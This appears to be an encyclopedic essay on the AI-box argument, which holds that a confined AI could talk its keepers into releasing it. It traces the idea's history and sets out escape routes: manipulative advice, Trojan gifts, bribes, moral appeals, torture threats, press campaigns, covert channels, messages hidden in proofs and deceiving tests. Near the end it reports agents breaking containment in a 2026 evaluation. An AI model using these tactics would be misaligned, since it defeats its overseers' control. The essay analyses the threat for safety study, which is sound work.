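# The argument that a boxed AI could talk its way out by offering a cure for cancer

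## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The AI-box argument belongs to the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Its proponents hold that locking a very capable AI inside a sealed computer would not make it safe, because the AI could talk somebody into letting it out. In a common illustration, a laboratory runs an AI far cleverer than its makers on a computer with no network connection, and only a few staff can communicate with it, through a text channel. The AI writes that it can cure cancer if they let it out, because it needs an internet connection to finish the work.

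This story has no standard version, and writers have used a cure as one example among several. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry by Bloom and Multicore on a forum for AI safety research, lists several ways an AI might win over its keeper. The AI might claim that it "needs outside resources to cure all diseases", promise its liberator enormous wealth and power, or claim that it alone can prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity. It might also predict a disaster, wait for it to happen, and then say that it could have prevented the disaster from outside the box.

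The argument depends on a few terms. A *box* cuts an AI off from the world except for a narrow channel, usually text, to a few people. Many authors write "containment" or "confinement" instead, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats the three words as synonyms. A *gatekeeper* is a person who talks to a boxed AI and can release it. *Release* means giving the AI access to the outside world, such as an internet connection, that its keepers cannot reliably take back. An AI is *misaligned* if it has goals that conflict with what its makers or humanity want; the word implies no malice. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, including persuasion. The argument requires an AI that is skilled at persuading people as well as at sciences such as chemistry.

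### Why a box looked like an obvious precaution

People have thought about physically restraining intelligent machines for almost as long as there have been computers. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, who remarked in 1951 that humans might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing mentioned this only in passing, and he thought that humans as a species should feel humbled even if it worked.

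In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo noted that people who quote Good often leave out this condition. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the passage in context.

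Good's proviso is strange because it makes human control depend on advice from the very machine that humans are trying to control. If the machine is docile, its advice is sound and there is little to worry about. Otherwise the advice is worthless, and Good gives no other plan in that sentence.

Keeping a machine in a box would seem to require much less docility from it, since it can touch nothing and its keepers can check its answers to their questions and discard any that look suspicious. Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed something close to this. According to Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Drexler expected superhuman intelligences in the near future and regarded them as a threat, but argued that people could surround them with rules or physical confinement so that "their results can be examined and used safely".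 Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution", but thought confinement impractical.

Drexler had already designed a box for a different danger. As the Foresight Institute describes it, his book *Engines of Creation* outlined a sealed laboratory for molecular machinery in which a researcher could build anything. At that scale, a few cubic microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) make a large workshop. A centimetre of wall around a micron-sized device is like kilometres of wall around a human being, and a spark of static electricity would instantly incinerate the device. With such protection, a researcher could experiment almost freely. An AI is harder to box in this way because people want information from it. Its box can't be completely sealed like the molecular laboratory, because it needs an opening for the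 answers, and somebody has to read what comes through.

Computer scientists reached the idea of containment differently. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) bases its definition of a contained machine on the "confinement problem" that Butler Lampson posed in 1973, about programs that leak information, and on Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 extension of that problem to AI. It also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed in 2010 that developers restrict advanced AI systems to simulated worlds until they understand how the systems tend to behave. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) argues that if an AI might act against human interests, it follows logically that people should contain it by controlling what passes between it and them.

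*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) also gives an everyday engineering reason for boxing an AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Developers test software before they use it, and prudent developers would test an AGI more than most. But if nobody yet knows what the system can do or what goals it has, the test itself may be dangerous. On this view, developers need a box to run the test in, much as security researchers run a virus on an isolated machine, and it would be careless to go without one.

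### The six premises

The argument against relying on a box runs through six premises.

1. Usefulness: a boxed AI is worth having only if people act on what it says.
2. Motive: a misaligned AI would gain from release and would seek it.
3. Offer: the AI can offer its keepers something that they value more than its continued confinement.
4. Concealment: the keepers cannot tell whether the AI making the offer is safe.
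5. Persuasion: sooner or later, someone who is able to release the AI agrees to do it.
6. Irreversibility: nobody can undo a release.

The conclusion is that a box cannot replace making the AI's goals safe.

Usefulness is on the list because a useful AI can't be perfectly sealed off. An AI at the bottom of a mine with its cables cut would worry nobody, but no one would pay to build it. Chalmers wrote that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", a phrase that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats. Babcock and his co-authors describe a milder case, in which keepers limit an AI to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions. The AI could then hardly talk its way out, but it would also be far less useful and much harder to develop and study.

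An AI could have a motive to escape without longing for freedom. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* cites the theory of "basic AI drives", which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goals would develop certain subgoals, including self-preservation, because they help with nearly everything else. Babcock and colleagues give the example of a very capable AI whose only objective is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores running and jumping, and then the game's bugs, which are as much a part of the world to the AI as electricity is to people. Human players have already used such bugs to make the console run arbitrary code, which would let a player write the largest number the score field can hold, 2³¹ − 1, directly into memory. If the software around the game stores scores in a wider format, the AI could score even higher, but only by getting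 out of the game and into the computer running it. Once it does, it has broken out of two restricted environments, and its score has jumped by orders of magnitude each time. It is now running on a server, where it might discover the internet and, through it, other games of Mario with low scores. Babcock and colleagues think that a wide range of motivational systems would lead to subgoals of this kind, "though certainly not all".

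The offer depends only on how the gatekeeper weighs the promised cure against the safety the box provides. It can work even if the AI has no cure, as long as the gatekeeper thinks it likely enough that the AI has one.

The comparison is treacherous because an AI can hide its aims. A safe AI that had found a cure and needed outside help to finish it would ask its gatekeeper for that help, but a misaligned AI that wanted to get out could send the same message, and the gatekeeper sees only the message. Testing the AI beforehand may not establish whether it is safe. Babcock and his co-authors expect that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. They add that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

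A much stronger claim sometimes appears alongside this one. *On Controllability of AI* recounts a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. If such an algorithm existed, it could also be used to decide whether any given program ever stops running, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that for all programs. But because the theorem is about arbitrary programs, it leaves open whether people could verify a particular AI, perhaps one they had designed to be verifiable. It also doesn't settle whether a particular AI could conceal something from the particular people reading its messages.

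The premise about persuasion claims only that a gatekeeper would give in "sooner or later", so it could be true even if some gatekeepers never gave in and none gave in quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation carries a one per cent chance of release, regardless of how the earlier ones went. The chance that the AI is still in its box after *n* conversations is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent after 100 and under one per cent after 500. A more direct reason for worry, according to Babcock and his co-authors, is that humans are "quite vulnerable to manipulation". They cite the AI-box experiment, a role-play game in which one person plays a boxed AI and another the gatekeeper.

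That arithmetic matters mainly because a release may be irreversible. If people could correct the mistake, they would notice the problem, disconnect the machine and find a stricter gatekeeper. But an AI with an internet connection might copy itself onto other computers and, as *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warns, avoid human attention until it was confident that it was beyond human control. The keepers therefore have to refuse every time, because a single release could be enough for the AI to escape permanently.

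### What follows, and two claims that do not

The conclusion depends on a distinction between limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it is trying to do. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) calls these confinement and goal safety. Confinement restricts an AI's ability to affect the rest of the world, so that it never gains a decisive strategic advantage (roughly, enough power to get its way against everyone else). Goal safety gives the AI goals that would not lead it to cause a catastrophe even if it gained that advantage. If the six premises hold, confinement eventually fails for a misaligned AI, and the outcome then depends on its goals. Good (1959) had already emphasized goals in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that intelligent machines might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing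 would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

The word "replace" limits the conclusion, which is compatible with boxes being worth building for tests, to buy time, or as one protection among several. Babcock and his co-authors accept that a sufficiently clever AI might convince an operator to let it out, and they spend the rest of their paper on how to build better containers. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly calls confinement an intuitive approach, lists manipulation of the human overseers as one of its weaknesses, and reports that researchers do not consider it an ideal long-term solution.

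People often confuse the argument with the claim that an AI could break out by technical means, by finding a flaw in the software that holds it or by sending signals through hardware that its makers thought was sealed. The AI in the Mario example gets out this way, without talking to anyone. Bloom and Multicore list two separate problems: whether people can stop an AI from interacting with the world, and whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out. Solving one doesn't solve the other, because an AI could persuade someone to open a flawless box, or escape through a software bug however stubborn its gatekeeper is. The argument from persuasion therefore doesn't depend on the box having a technical flaw.

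The other claim is that nobody should build such an AI. A person who accepts all six premises may well come to agree, but would need further premises about what else could make an AI safe and whether anyone could enforce a ban. Two of the earliest writers on the subject, Good and Vinge, disagreed with the claim. Good worried about whether the machine would be docile, but he opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge doubted that either boxes or bans would work. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a great advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

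## How the argument was stated from 1993 to 2018

Writers who thought a box would fail gave quite different accounts of how the AI would get out. In some the AI gives good advice or pays a bribe, while in others it makes a threat or wins over the press. Several never mention a cure for anything. The differences matter because a gatekeeper who could resist one approach might fall for another.

### Advice from a faster mind

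In an essay he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only limited data access to their "masters" outside, who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He had "little doubt" that the prisoner, over a period of years in the prisoner's time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

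This prisoner gets out without ever asking for release, because the masters want help and follow advice that lets the prisoner out. Vinge doesn't say what the advice might be. As a hypothetical example, the keepers of a boxed AI want cheaper electricity, and the AI recommends a way of running the power grid that works very well but that only the AI can operate. The keepers might then connect the AI to the grid themselves and think the idea was their own.

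If the prisoner in the house thinks a million times faster than the masters outside, a master who takes a minute to type a question gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next move. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman", since it is only a human-level mind running fast, and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would still give it more than 57,000 years of thought. He expected a truly superhuman mind to be better in kind as well as faster, and remarked that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. The house is therefore meant as an easy case for the masters, because the prisoner is no cleverer than they are.

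Confining an AI may be easier than Vinge allowed. His prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, so if they take an hour to reply, the prisoner waits more than a century for the answer, and it learns about them only through the channel. Long thought helps most with problems that thought alone can solve. Predicting how a particular stranger will react to a particular sentence depends partly on experience, which the prisoner gets only at the masters' pace.

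In a slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote only that the prisoner could "come up with a way to escape", which could include ways that need no persuasion, such as picking the lock. Readers who know only this version have missed the part about persuasion.

### The mailing-list thread of December 1998

The debate continued on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human life. They had already spent much of September 1998 on Vinge's ideas. In one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney examined the analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. If the analogy held, trying to predict a posthuman's behaviour would be hopeless. Three months later, some members tried to make such predictions.

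On 9 December Brian Atkins asked the list whether anyone had discussed the secure containment of an AI. Many members seemed to believe that an AI would break out whatever its keepers did, which he found "a little far-fetched". Billy Brown (1998) replied the same day with six reasons to believe it. Three were that no one had ever made a perfectly secure program, that a superintelligence would need far more complex programs, and that it would be a better programmer than any human hacker. But Brown thought that even a perfect seal would fail, because people have to talk to an AI to have any idea what it is like. He argued that it could then persuade or bribe someone to let it out, or "give away" fantastically valuable programs that contain seeds of itself. Such a program is a *Trojan gift*, something useful that a boxed AI hands over and that also serves the AI's hidden purpose.

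In Brown's last two routes, the AI appeals to people other than the gatekeeper. It could try to convince them that it is a person and that its keepers hold it as a slave. If it acted as its own lawyer, he expected the keepers to lose the case. It could also give interviews, and Brown invited the list to imagine the press campaign that a "poor, helpless, exploited" AI could mount. He added that he was only human and had thought of all this "in the space of 15 minutes", and asked what something with an IQ of 1,000 would think of.

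Much of Brown's case depends on that closing question, which is weaker than it looks. The keepers have many approaches to guard against, but some would work only if the keepers were careless, for example by letting reporters in. Atkins (1998) made roughly this objection within the hour. He described a large company that builds its own "slave" superintelligence to take down its rivals, and keeps it in a physically secure building with no outside connection and very strict procedures for the staff. He thought this should contain it unless there was "some kind of silly plot device", as on television.

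Atkins's company shuts out reporters, and probably the courts as well. But it still needs staff, and because it built the AI to beat its rivals, it will have to take the AI's plans out of the building and act on them. Vinge's helpful advice can therefore get out even if no outsider ever enters the facility.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later devised the AI-box experiment, argued in the same thread that the staff would be a weak point even if they were careful. Human brains have a great deal of complex machinery for persuasion, and their defences evolved against other humans, who attack in particular ways. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence that fully understood this machinery could exploit the gaps in those defences. It would need only one person to create an opening, which it could then widen by other methods. He thought that anyone who relied on containment was risking the planet on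 the assumption that everything would go right.

Yudkowsky offered no experiment in support of this, and in 1998 nobody could have run one with a superhuman persuader. People learn to resist tricks they recognize, such as a salesman's patter or a con man's pressure to hurry. If Yudkowsky was right, a gatekeeper's experience with such tricks is weak evidence that the gatekeeper could resist ones no human has ever tried.

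### Chalmers and the information that leaks in

Chalmers stated the argument much more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He wanted developers to keep such systems in simulated worlds at first, and he called the ideal version, from which nothing leaks out, a "leakproof singularity".

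Chalmers thought this ideal was impossible or pointless, partly for the same reason that supports the usefulness premise. Even watching the AI lets some information out of its world.

Chalmers's other reason is that the creators of the virtual world will presumably be able to give the AI more access if they choose, such as an internet connection or machinery that it can control. Many of the benefits of an AI+ may depend on such access, so the creators have a good reason to grant it. An AI that knows about them can tell them what it would do with more access. Chalmers's examples are "curing disease, ending poverty", and saving people who might otherwise die "in the coming days and months". An AI++ could reverse-engineer human psychology to work out which promises would persuade its creators.

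Chalmers therefore worried as much about what gets into the box as about what gets out. He had presented these ideas at a conference in New York the year before, and David Wood's *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009) quotes him saying that the key is "preventing information from leaking in". An AI would find it hard to tailor an appeal to people it knows nothing about. But Chalmers argued that an AI++ that has read human texts could model its observers without speaking to them, and then behave in whatever way would make them let it out. If they withheld the texts, it might still infer something about its designers from quirks in its world. If they removed every quirk they could find, it might devise a strategy based only on the possibility that designers exist. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to escape "almost certainly will".

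He was more hopeful about AI and AI+. If communication with these systems was limited, people might be able to observe them safely, at least at first. He still recommended developing AI in virtual worlds first.

Chalmers's argument about AI++ assumes without argument that some message would make at least one of the people with access open the box. An AI that understood its gatekeeper perfectly would know which messages, if any, would work on that person. If there were none, this knowledge would not help, just as a perfect player cannot force a win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who knows the game. It seems likely enough that such a message exists if many people have access and they have years to talk.

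The discussion around Chalmers also bears on Brown's idea that the AI might plead for its freedom. Chalmers wrote that if the simulated AIs are conscious, switching off the simulation would be "a form of genocide", and he suggested slowing it down instead. Martin Budden, a reader who commented on Wood's report, found caging an intelligence "repugnant", however comfortable the cage. Brown, when he listed the slavery claim as an escape route, had added that slavery was "exactly what is happening". All three took these positions without having met an AI that asked for anything. If an AI made the moral case, which might even be true, some of its keepers might already believe it.

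### A threat against the gatekeeper

Stuart Armstrong, who also wrote papers on oracle AIs (AIs confined to answering questions), described a much nastier approach in a 2010 forum post, *The AI in a box boxes you*. The AI tells its gatekeeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years.

If Dave is callous enough to refuse, the AI explains that every copy will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and will have the same conversation. It says it will begin torturing only the copies that decide not to let it out. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

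If there are *N* copies whose experiences match those of the original, Dave cannot tell from anything he sees or remembers which one he is. If he thinks each possibility equally likely, his chance of being the original is 1/(*N* + 1), or about one in three million if the AI makes three million copies. On that reasoning, he is almost certainly a copy who will suffer if he refuses. A gatekeeper who cares only about himself then seems to have an overwhelming reason to give in. The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended this kind of reasoning in the case of Dr. Evil, a villain who learns that somebody has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders.

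Bloom and Multicore list this threat among the "more speculative" ways out. To carry it out, the AI must know Dave's mind in enough detail to copy it, and it is hard to see how it could learn that much from a text conversation. It must also have the computing power to run millions of copies from inside the box. An AI that could do all this would hardly need to threaten Dave, because it could test messages on the copies until one made them open the box, and then send that message to him.

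Dave can also adopt a policy of switching off any AI that makes such a threat. An AI able to simulate him would foresee this and have no reason to threaten him. Only the real Dave can release the AI, and it cannot torture him while it stays boxed. But a Dave who doesn't know whether he is real may still let it out to protect himself in case he is a copy.

For the argument about boxes, the threat has a more ordinary weakness, which is that it reveals to Dave what kind of AI he is dealing with. A safe AI would presumably not threaten to torture millions of people to get out, so a gatekeeper who receives this message has learned what the concealment premise says he cannot find out. An offer of a cure reveals much less about whether the AI is safe.

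### From a security problem to an escape story

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took up Chalmers's problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012). He sought a more secure arrangement, though not a perfect seal, that "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the superintelligence. His later essay *The AI containment problem* explains a distinction from Butler Lampson's original work on the confinement problem, between legitimate channels, which designers build on purpose, such as a text terminal, and covert channels, which they do not anticipate. For instance, a boxed AI that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send hidden signals in Morse code.

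An AI that wants to persuade somebody does not need the fan, because it can write its plea on the terminal. Yampolskiy thought long-term confinement was unlikely to work and hoped only to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider public with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). John Danaher, who summarized the book for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, describes the strictest box Bostrom considers, in which people type questions to the AI and it can answer only "yes" or "no". Bostrom was sceptical even of this, because the AI could still manipulate the people typing. Danaher grants that it would be difficult for an AI to trick anyone with single words.

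Bostrom treated social manipulation as one of six general powers that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, and he did not tie the escape to any particular offer. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, the uses of social manipulation include escaping human control and winning support. Bostrom argued in the same chapter that an AI that was brilliant at chemistry but hopeless with people might build the social skills it lacked if it had strong skills in AI research. This argument is weaker for a boxed AI, whose keepers might notice it redesigning itself or might never give it the means to do so.

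In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom says that nobody should expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time". "Even for a short time" is a much stronger claim than the premise that somebody gives in sooner or later. It also largely rules out Yampolskiy's hope of buying time, although Bostrom accepted that limiting what an AI can do might be useful in the early stages of building one.

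The most detailed escape in these works is fictional. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a company team, the Omegas, who keep a superintelligence called Prometheus in a building that blocks all wireless signals. Prometheus has no internet connection, but the Omegas have given it a copy of much of the world's data, which Chalmers had warned against. It learns to tell the operators apart by the timing of their keystrokes. By matching a few unusual spelling and syntax errors against writing samples in its data, it identifies the man on the night shift as Steve, a junior member of the team whose wife recently died in a traffic accident.

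One night she appears on Steve's screen. Prometheus has built her from her videos, posts and published stories, and it covers the gaps in her memory by keeping Steve too moved to ask questions. She begs him to type "yes" if it is really him. When she wants to see him, he turns on the camera, which lets Prometheus improve its imitation by watching how he reacts. They agree to tell nobody. The following night he brings in her old laptop and connects it to the terminal so that she can recover her memories from her diaries and emails. She gives him a video message to watch at home, in which she says that Prometheus could bring her back in a biological body if the Omegas would let it do more.

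Steve never decides about that, because Prometheus copies itself out before the half-hour video ends. It breaks into the laptop within seconds of his connecting it and loads it with hidden software. While he watches the video, the software spreads to a neighbour's network and from there to computers around the world. Those computers attack the Omegas' terminal computer from outside and give Prometheus unrestricted internet access.

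The story is weak evidence, since Tegmark decides what Steve does. But it shows how a person might release an AI without ever agreeing to. Steve says yes to four or five small things, most of which seem harmless to him, and the escape is over before the largest promise has to be kept. Tegmark notes that stricter rules, such as requiring two people at the terminal, would have helped against manipulation, but he thinks a whole group might still defect because Prometheus could offer people "so much of what they craved".

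In one version of Tegmark's scenario, Prometheus also has an unusual motive for escaping, because the Omegas have told it to help humanity flourish as fast as possible. Tegmark compares Prometheus to an adult whom a group of five-year-olds has locked in a cell after a disease has killed everyone older. The children want the adult's help but veto anything that looks like an escape plan, such as a demonstration of how to plant food. The adult would try to get out for the children's own good. By the same reasoning, an AI might seek release, and deceive people to get it, without being misaligned in any obvious way. But the escape of an AI that really wanted humanity to flourish might not be a disaster, so the comparison supports the claim that an AI might want to escape better than it supports the fear of what would follow.

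### Where the cancer cure belongs

These works describe six routes out of the box. None of them has the AI offer a cancer cure, but an AI could use that offer in any of the six, as the invented examples in the last column show.

| Route | How it opens the box | Where it appears | A version with a cancer cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The keepers follow a recommendation that also frees the AI | Vinge | The AI recommends an automated laboratory that only it can run |
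| Gift | The keepers use something that has a hidden purpose | Brown; the video in Tegmark | A program for designing drugs carries a copy of the AI |
| Bribe | The gatekeeper trades release for a personal reward | Brown; the wife's return in Tegmark | The AI offers to treat the gatekeeper's own tumour |
| Moral appeal | The gatekeeper decides that it is wrong to keep the AI in | Brown; Chalmers | The AI points out how many patients die each day it stays boxed |
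| Threat | The gatekeeper fears what the AI will do if it stays in | Armstrong | The AI says it will destroy a cure it has already found |
| Public pressure | Outsiders force the keepers' hand | Brown | Patients' families campaign for the AI's release |

In the usual story, the AI says that it can cure cancer if its keepers let it out. The offer resembles a bribe because the AI asks for something in return, but it works as a moral appeal, since most of the benefit goes to strangers who are ill and the gatekeeper may gain nothing personally. This is very close to what Chalmers had in mind when he wrote of people who might die in the coming months. The story also draws partly on Vinge's advice. When the AI says that it needs an internet connection to finish the work, release becomes a step in the research, so the gatekeeper can't ask for the cure before letting the AI out.

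The routes also differ in whether anybody knowingly lets the AI out. People who give in to a bribe, a moral appeal or a threat have decided to release it. Those who take its advice or run what it gives them may believe throughout that they are keeping a strict rule against release. The persuasion premise, which has someone agree to release the AI, fits these last cases only loosely, because the keepers agree only to something that looks useful. To prevent such escapes, they would have to refuse the AI's useful work as well as its requests for release, and under the usefulness premise a box that requires this is not worth having.

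Nobody can show who first used a cure for cancer as the offer. Chalmers wrote only of "curing disease", and the wiki entry by Bloom and Multicore, in which the AI promises to cure all diseases, has no date that would settle the matter. A story that Carl Feynman wrote in 2001 is one early candidate, and the rules of Yudkowsky's 2002 role-play games use a cure for cancer as an example. By 2018 the example had appeared in astronomy, in a paper by Michael Hippke and John Learned about an AI that arrives in a message from aliens. People had long used a cure for cancer as shorthand for the best thing science could deliver, so several writers may have thought of it independently, perhaps in conversations or emails that nobody kept.

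## Whether a boxed AI can be both useful and safe

Vinge's prisoner got free by giving advice, which the masters followed without meaning to release anybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares turn this into a general objection in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI whose computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete would be "safe, but useless". If developers instead let it talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of gaining miraculous new technology, the AI could act on the world through her, because building things that no human could have invented will almost certainly require her to do many things she doesn't understand.

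Even if Alice isn't gullible and refuses every request for release, she could still build a machine with something in it that only the AI knows about. Checking the design first would be like trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick her. Yudkowsky and Soares do think that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but they complain that people often mistake this for their argument.

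Yudkowsky had already argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people cannot inspect a powerful AI's output to find out whether its consequences will be good. He gives the example of somebody in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. They still wouldn't know why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered. If people could foresee every effect of the AI's plan, he argues, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans at that kind of problem. That last step is too quick, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it.

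### Answers that need no trust

Breaking a very large number into its prime factors can take longer than a human lifetime, but anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors together, even if they came from someone dishonest. Similarly, a simple program can check a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is in a formal language. *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that this check works equally well whether or not the AI that wrote the proof is aligned.

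*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a forum post responding to *AGI Ruin*, proposes a box based on this principle. The keepers ask a formally specified question, and the box lets out only a provably correct answer. The post explains that, ideally, the question has only one possible answer, so the AI can only give it or fail to. But a theorem usually has many proofs, and an AI that can choose among them could hide a message in its choice. *Relevant limited AI* describes a stricter box, in which a program checks the proof, outputs a 1 if it is valid and a 0 otherwise, and then discards it. The keepers learn from a 1 only that the theorem has a proof, and they learn very little from a 0, since the AI may have failed on purpose.

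An objection on the same page is that nobody has a plan for saving the world with such a machine. Yudkowsky sets that standard because he expects somebody else to build a more dangerous AI within months or a few years, however safe the first one is. But the usefulness premise requires only that people act on what the AI says, and mathematicians can act on a checked theorem without trusting its source. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had wondered about for more than 160 years. A boxed AI can therefore be both useful and fairly safe if it produces theorems, but this is harder to achieve with a cure for cancer.

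### How far a treatment resembles a proof

A new drug, like a proof, can be checked without trusting its inventor. A clinical trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and this works no matter who or what designed the molecule. Doctors don't need to understand how the drug works, either. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The thirteenth-century people in Yudkowsky's example could likewise have found out what the air conditioner does by running it, if they had a supply of electricity.

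But unlike a proof, which covers every case, a trial covers only the patients in it, the period it runs for and the effects that somebody thought to measure. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 per cent chance that it kills nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients. Ordinary drugs have such flaws by accident. A misaligned AI that knew how the trial worked could design a drug whose harm the trial would miss, for instance because it appeared ten years later.

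In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a paper for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) doubts for a related reason that testing can certify powerful AI systems as safe. He prefers proofs because such systems might exploit situations beyond human experience. But a proof that a drug is harmless needs a mathematical model of the body, and is only as good as that model. No existing model is good enough, though Dalrymple expects that people will eventually build models of the physical world that are, and that humans can audit.

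The risk depends on what the AI hands over. A molecule of a few dozen atoms leaves little room for a hidden purpose, far less than a computer program or an engineered virus. The keepers can also limit the AI's choice. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only pick from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. Keepers might list 1,024 known compounds and ask which to test next against a tumour. The answer would carry ten bits of information and name a compound they were already willing to test. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest judging an oracle's choice of research project by funding it alongside a random project from the list and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. The same method could work for compounds.

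Such an oracle might save years of wasted trials. But it could not suggest a compound that wasn't on the list, which is probably what most people imagine when they think of an AI curing cancer. The dilemma about Alice applies in full only to such inventions.

### Why an AI would want to leave

A boxed AI needs a gatekeeper mainly because it may have a reason to leave. The usual argument that it would have one is the theory of basic AI drives, also called *instrumental convergence* because very different goals lead to the same subgoals. The American computer scientist Omohundro (2016) explains the theory with a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. The robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play while it is off, so it should try to stop people from switching it off. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro had already argued that the robot would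 also want more computing power, money for chess books and tutors, and perhaps copies of itself in several places, so that losing one would matter less.

The argument assumes that a boxed AI has a final goal and writes whatever it expects will best serve that goal. Computing power, money, information and time help with most goals, and far more of them are available outside the box than inside. As long as the keepers hold the AI, they can also switch it off or change its goals. Release would therefore help an AI whether its goal is to play chess, design drugs or collect paperclips. This gives the AI a reason to seek release unless something in its goals counts against it, such as respect for what the keepers want.

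*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes this. Tarsney's agents value a situation by the best plan they could follow from there. An AI that gets out and can still do everything it could do in the box is therefore at least as well off as before, because having more plans to choose from cannot make the best one worse. But an escape attempt may fail and lead the keepers to switch the AI off. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He also proves that no measure of power ranks all the options an agent might face, so the claim is often no help in predicting what an agent with unknown goals will do. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. These might include a superintelligence whose gatekeeper is wavering, but they do not include a modest AI with alert keepers.

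An AI may not try to get out even if release would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI might stay in its box for similar reasons. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what an AI would do, since a misaligned one could give the same answer.

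Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by counting goals. Suppose a boxed AI can bring about one outcome from inside the box and nine others only from outside. If its preferences are random, its favourite outcome lies outside nine times in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general theorem of this kind in 2021. Thorstad replies with the example of Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go there and stay. Keepers could then hold most AIs by adding enough harmless outcomes to the box. With 90 kinds of sheep-counting inside and nine outcomes outside, the favourite would lie inside ten times in eleven. But a clever AI would presumably see little difference between the kinds of sheep-counting, and if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will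 prefer.

Real behaviour is better evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,200 OpenAI agents set up an unauthorized message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in which some tasks had no legitimate solution. Hundreds of them broke containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to them, without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat. That is close to what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. But these agents had tools and tasks to complete, and were not limited to answering questions.

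### Whether a question-answerer wants anything

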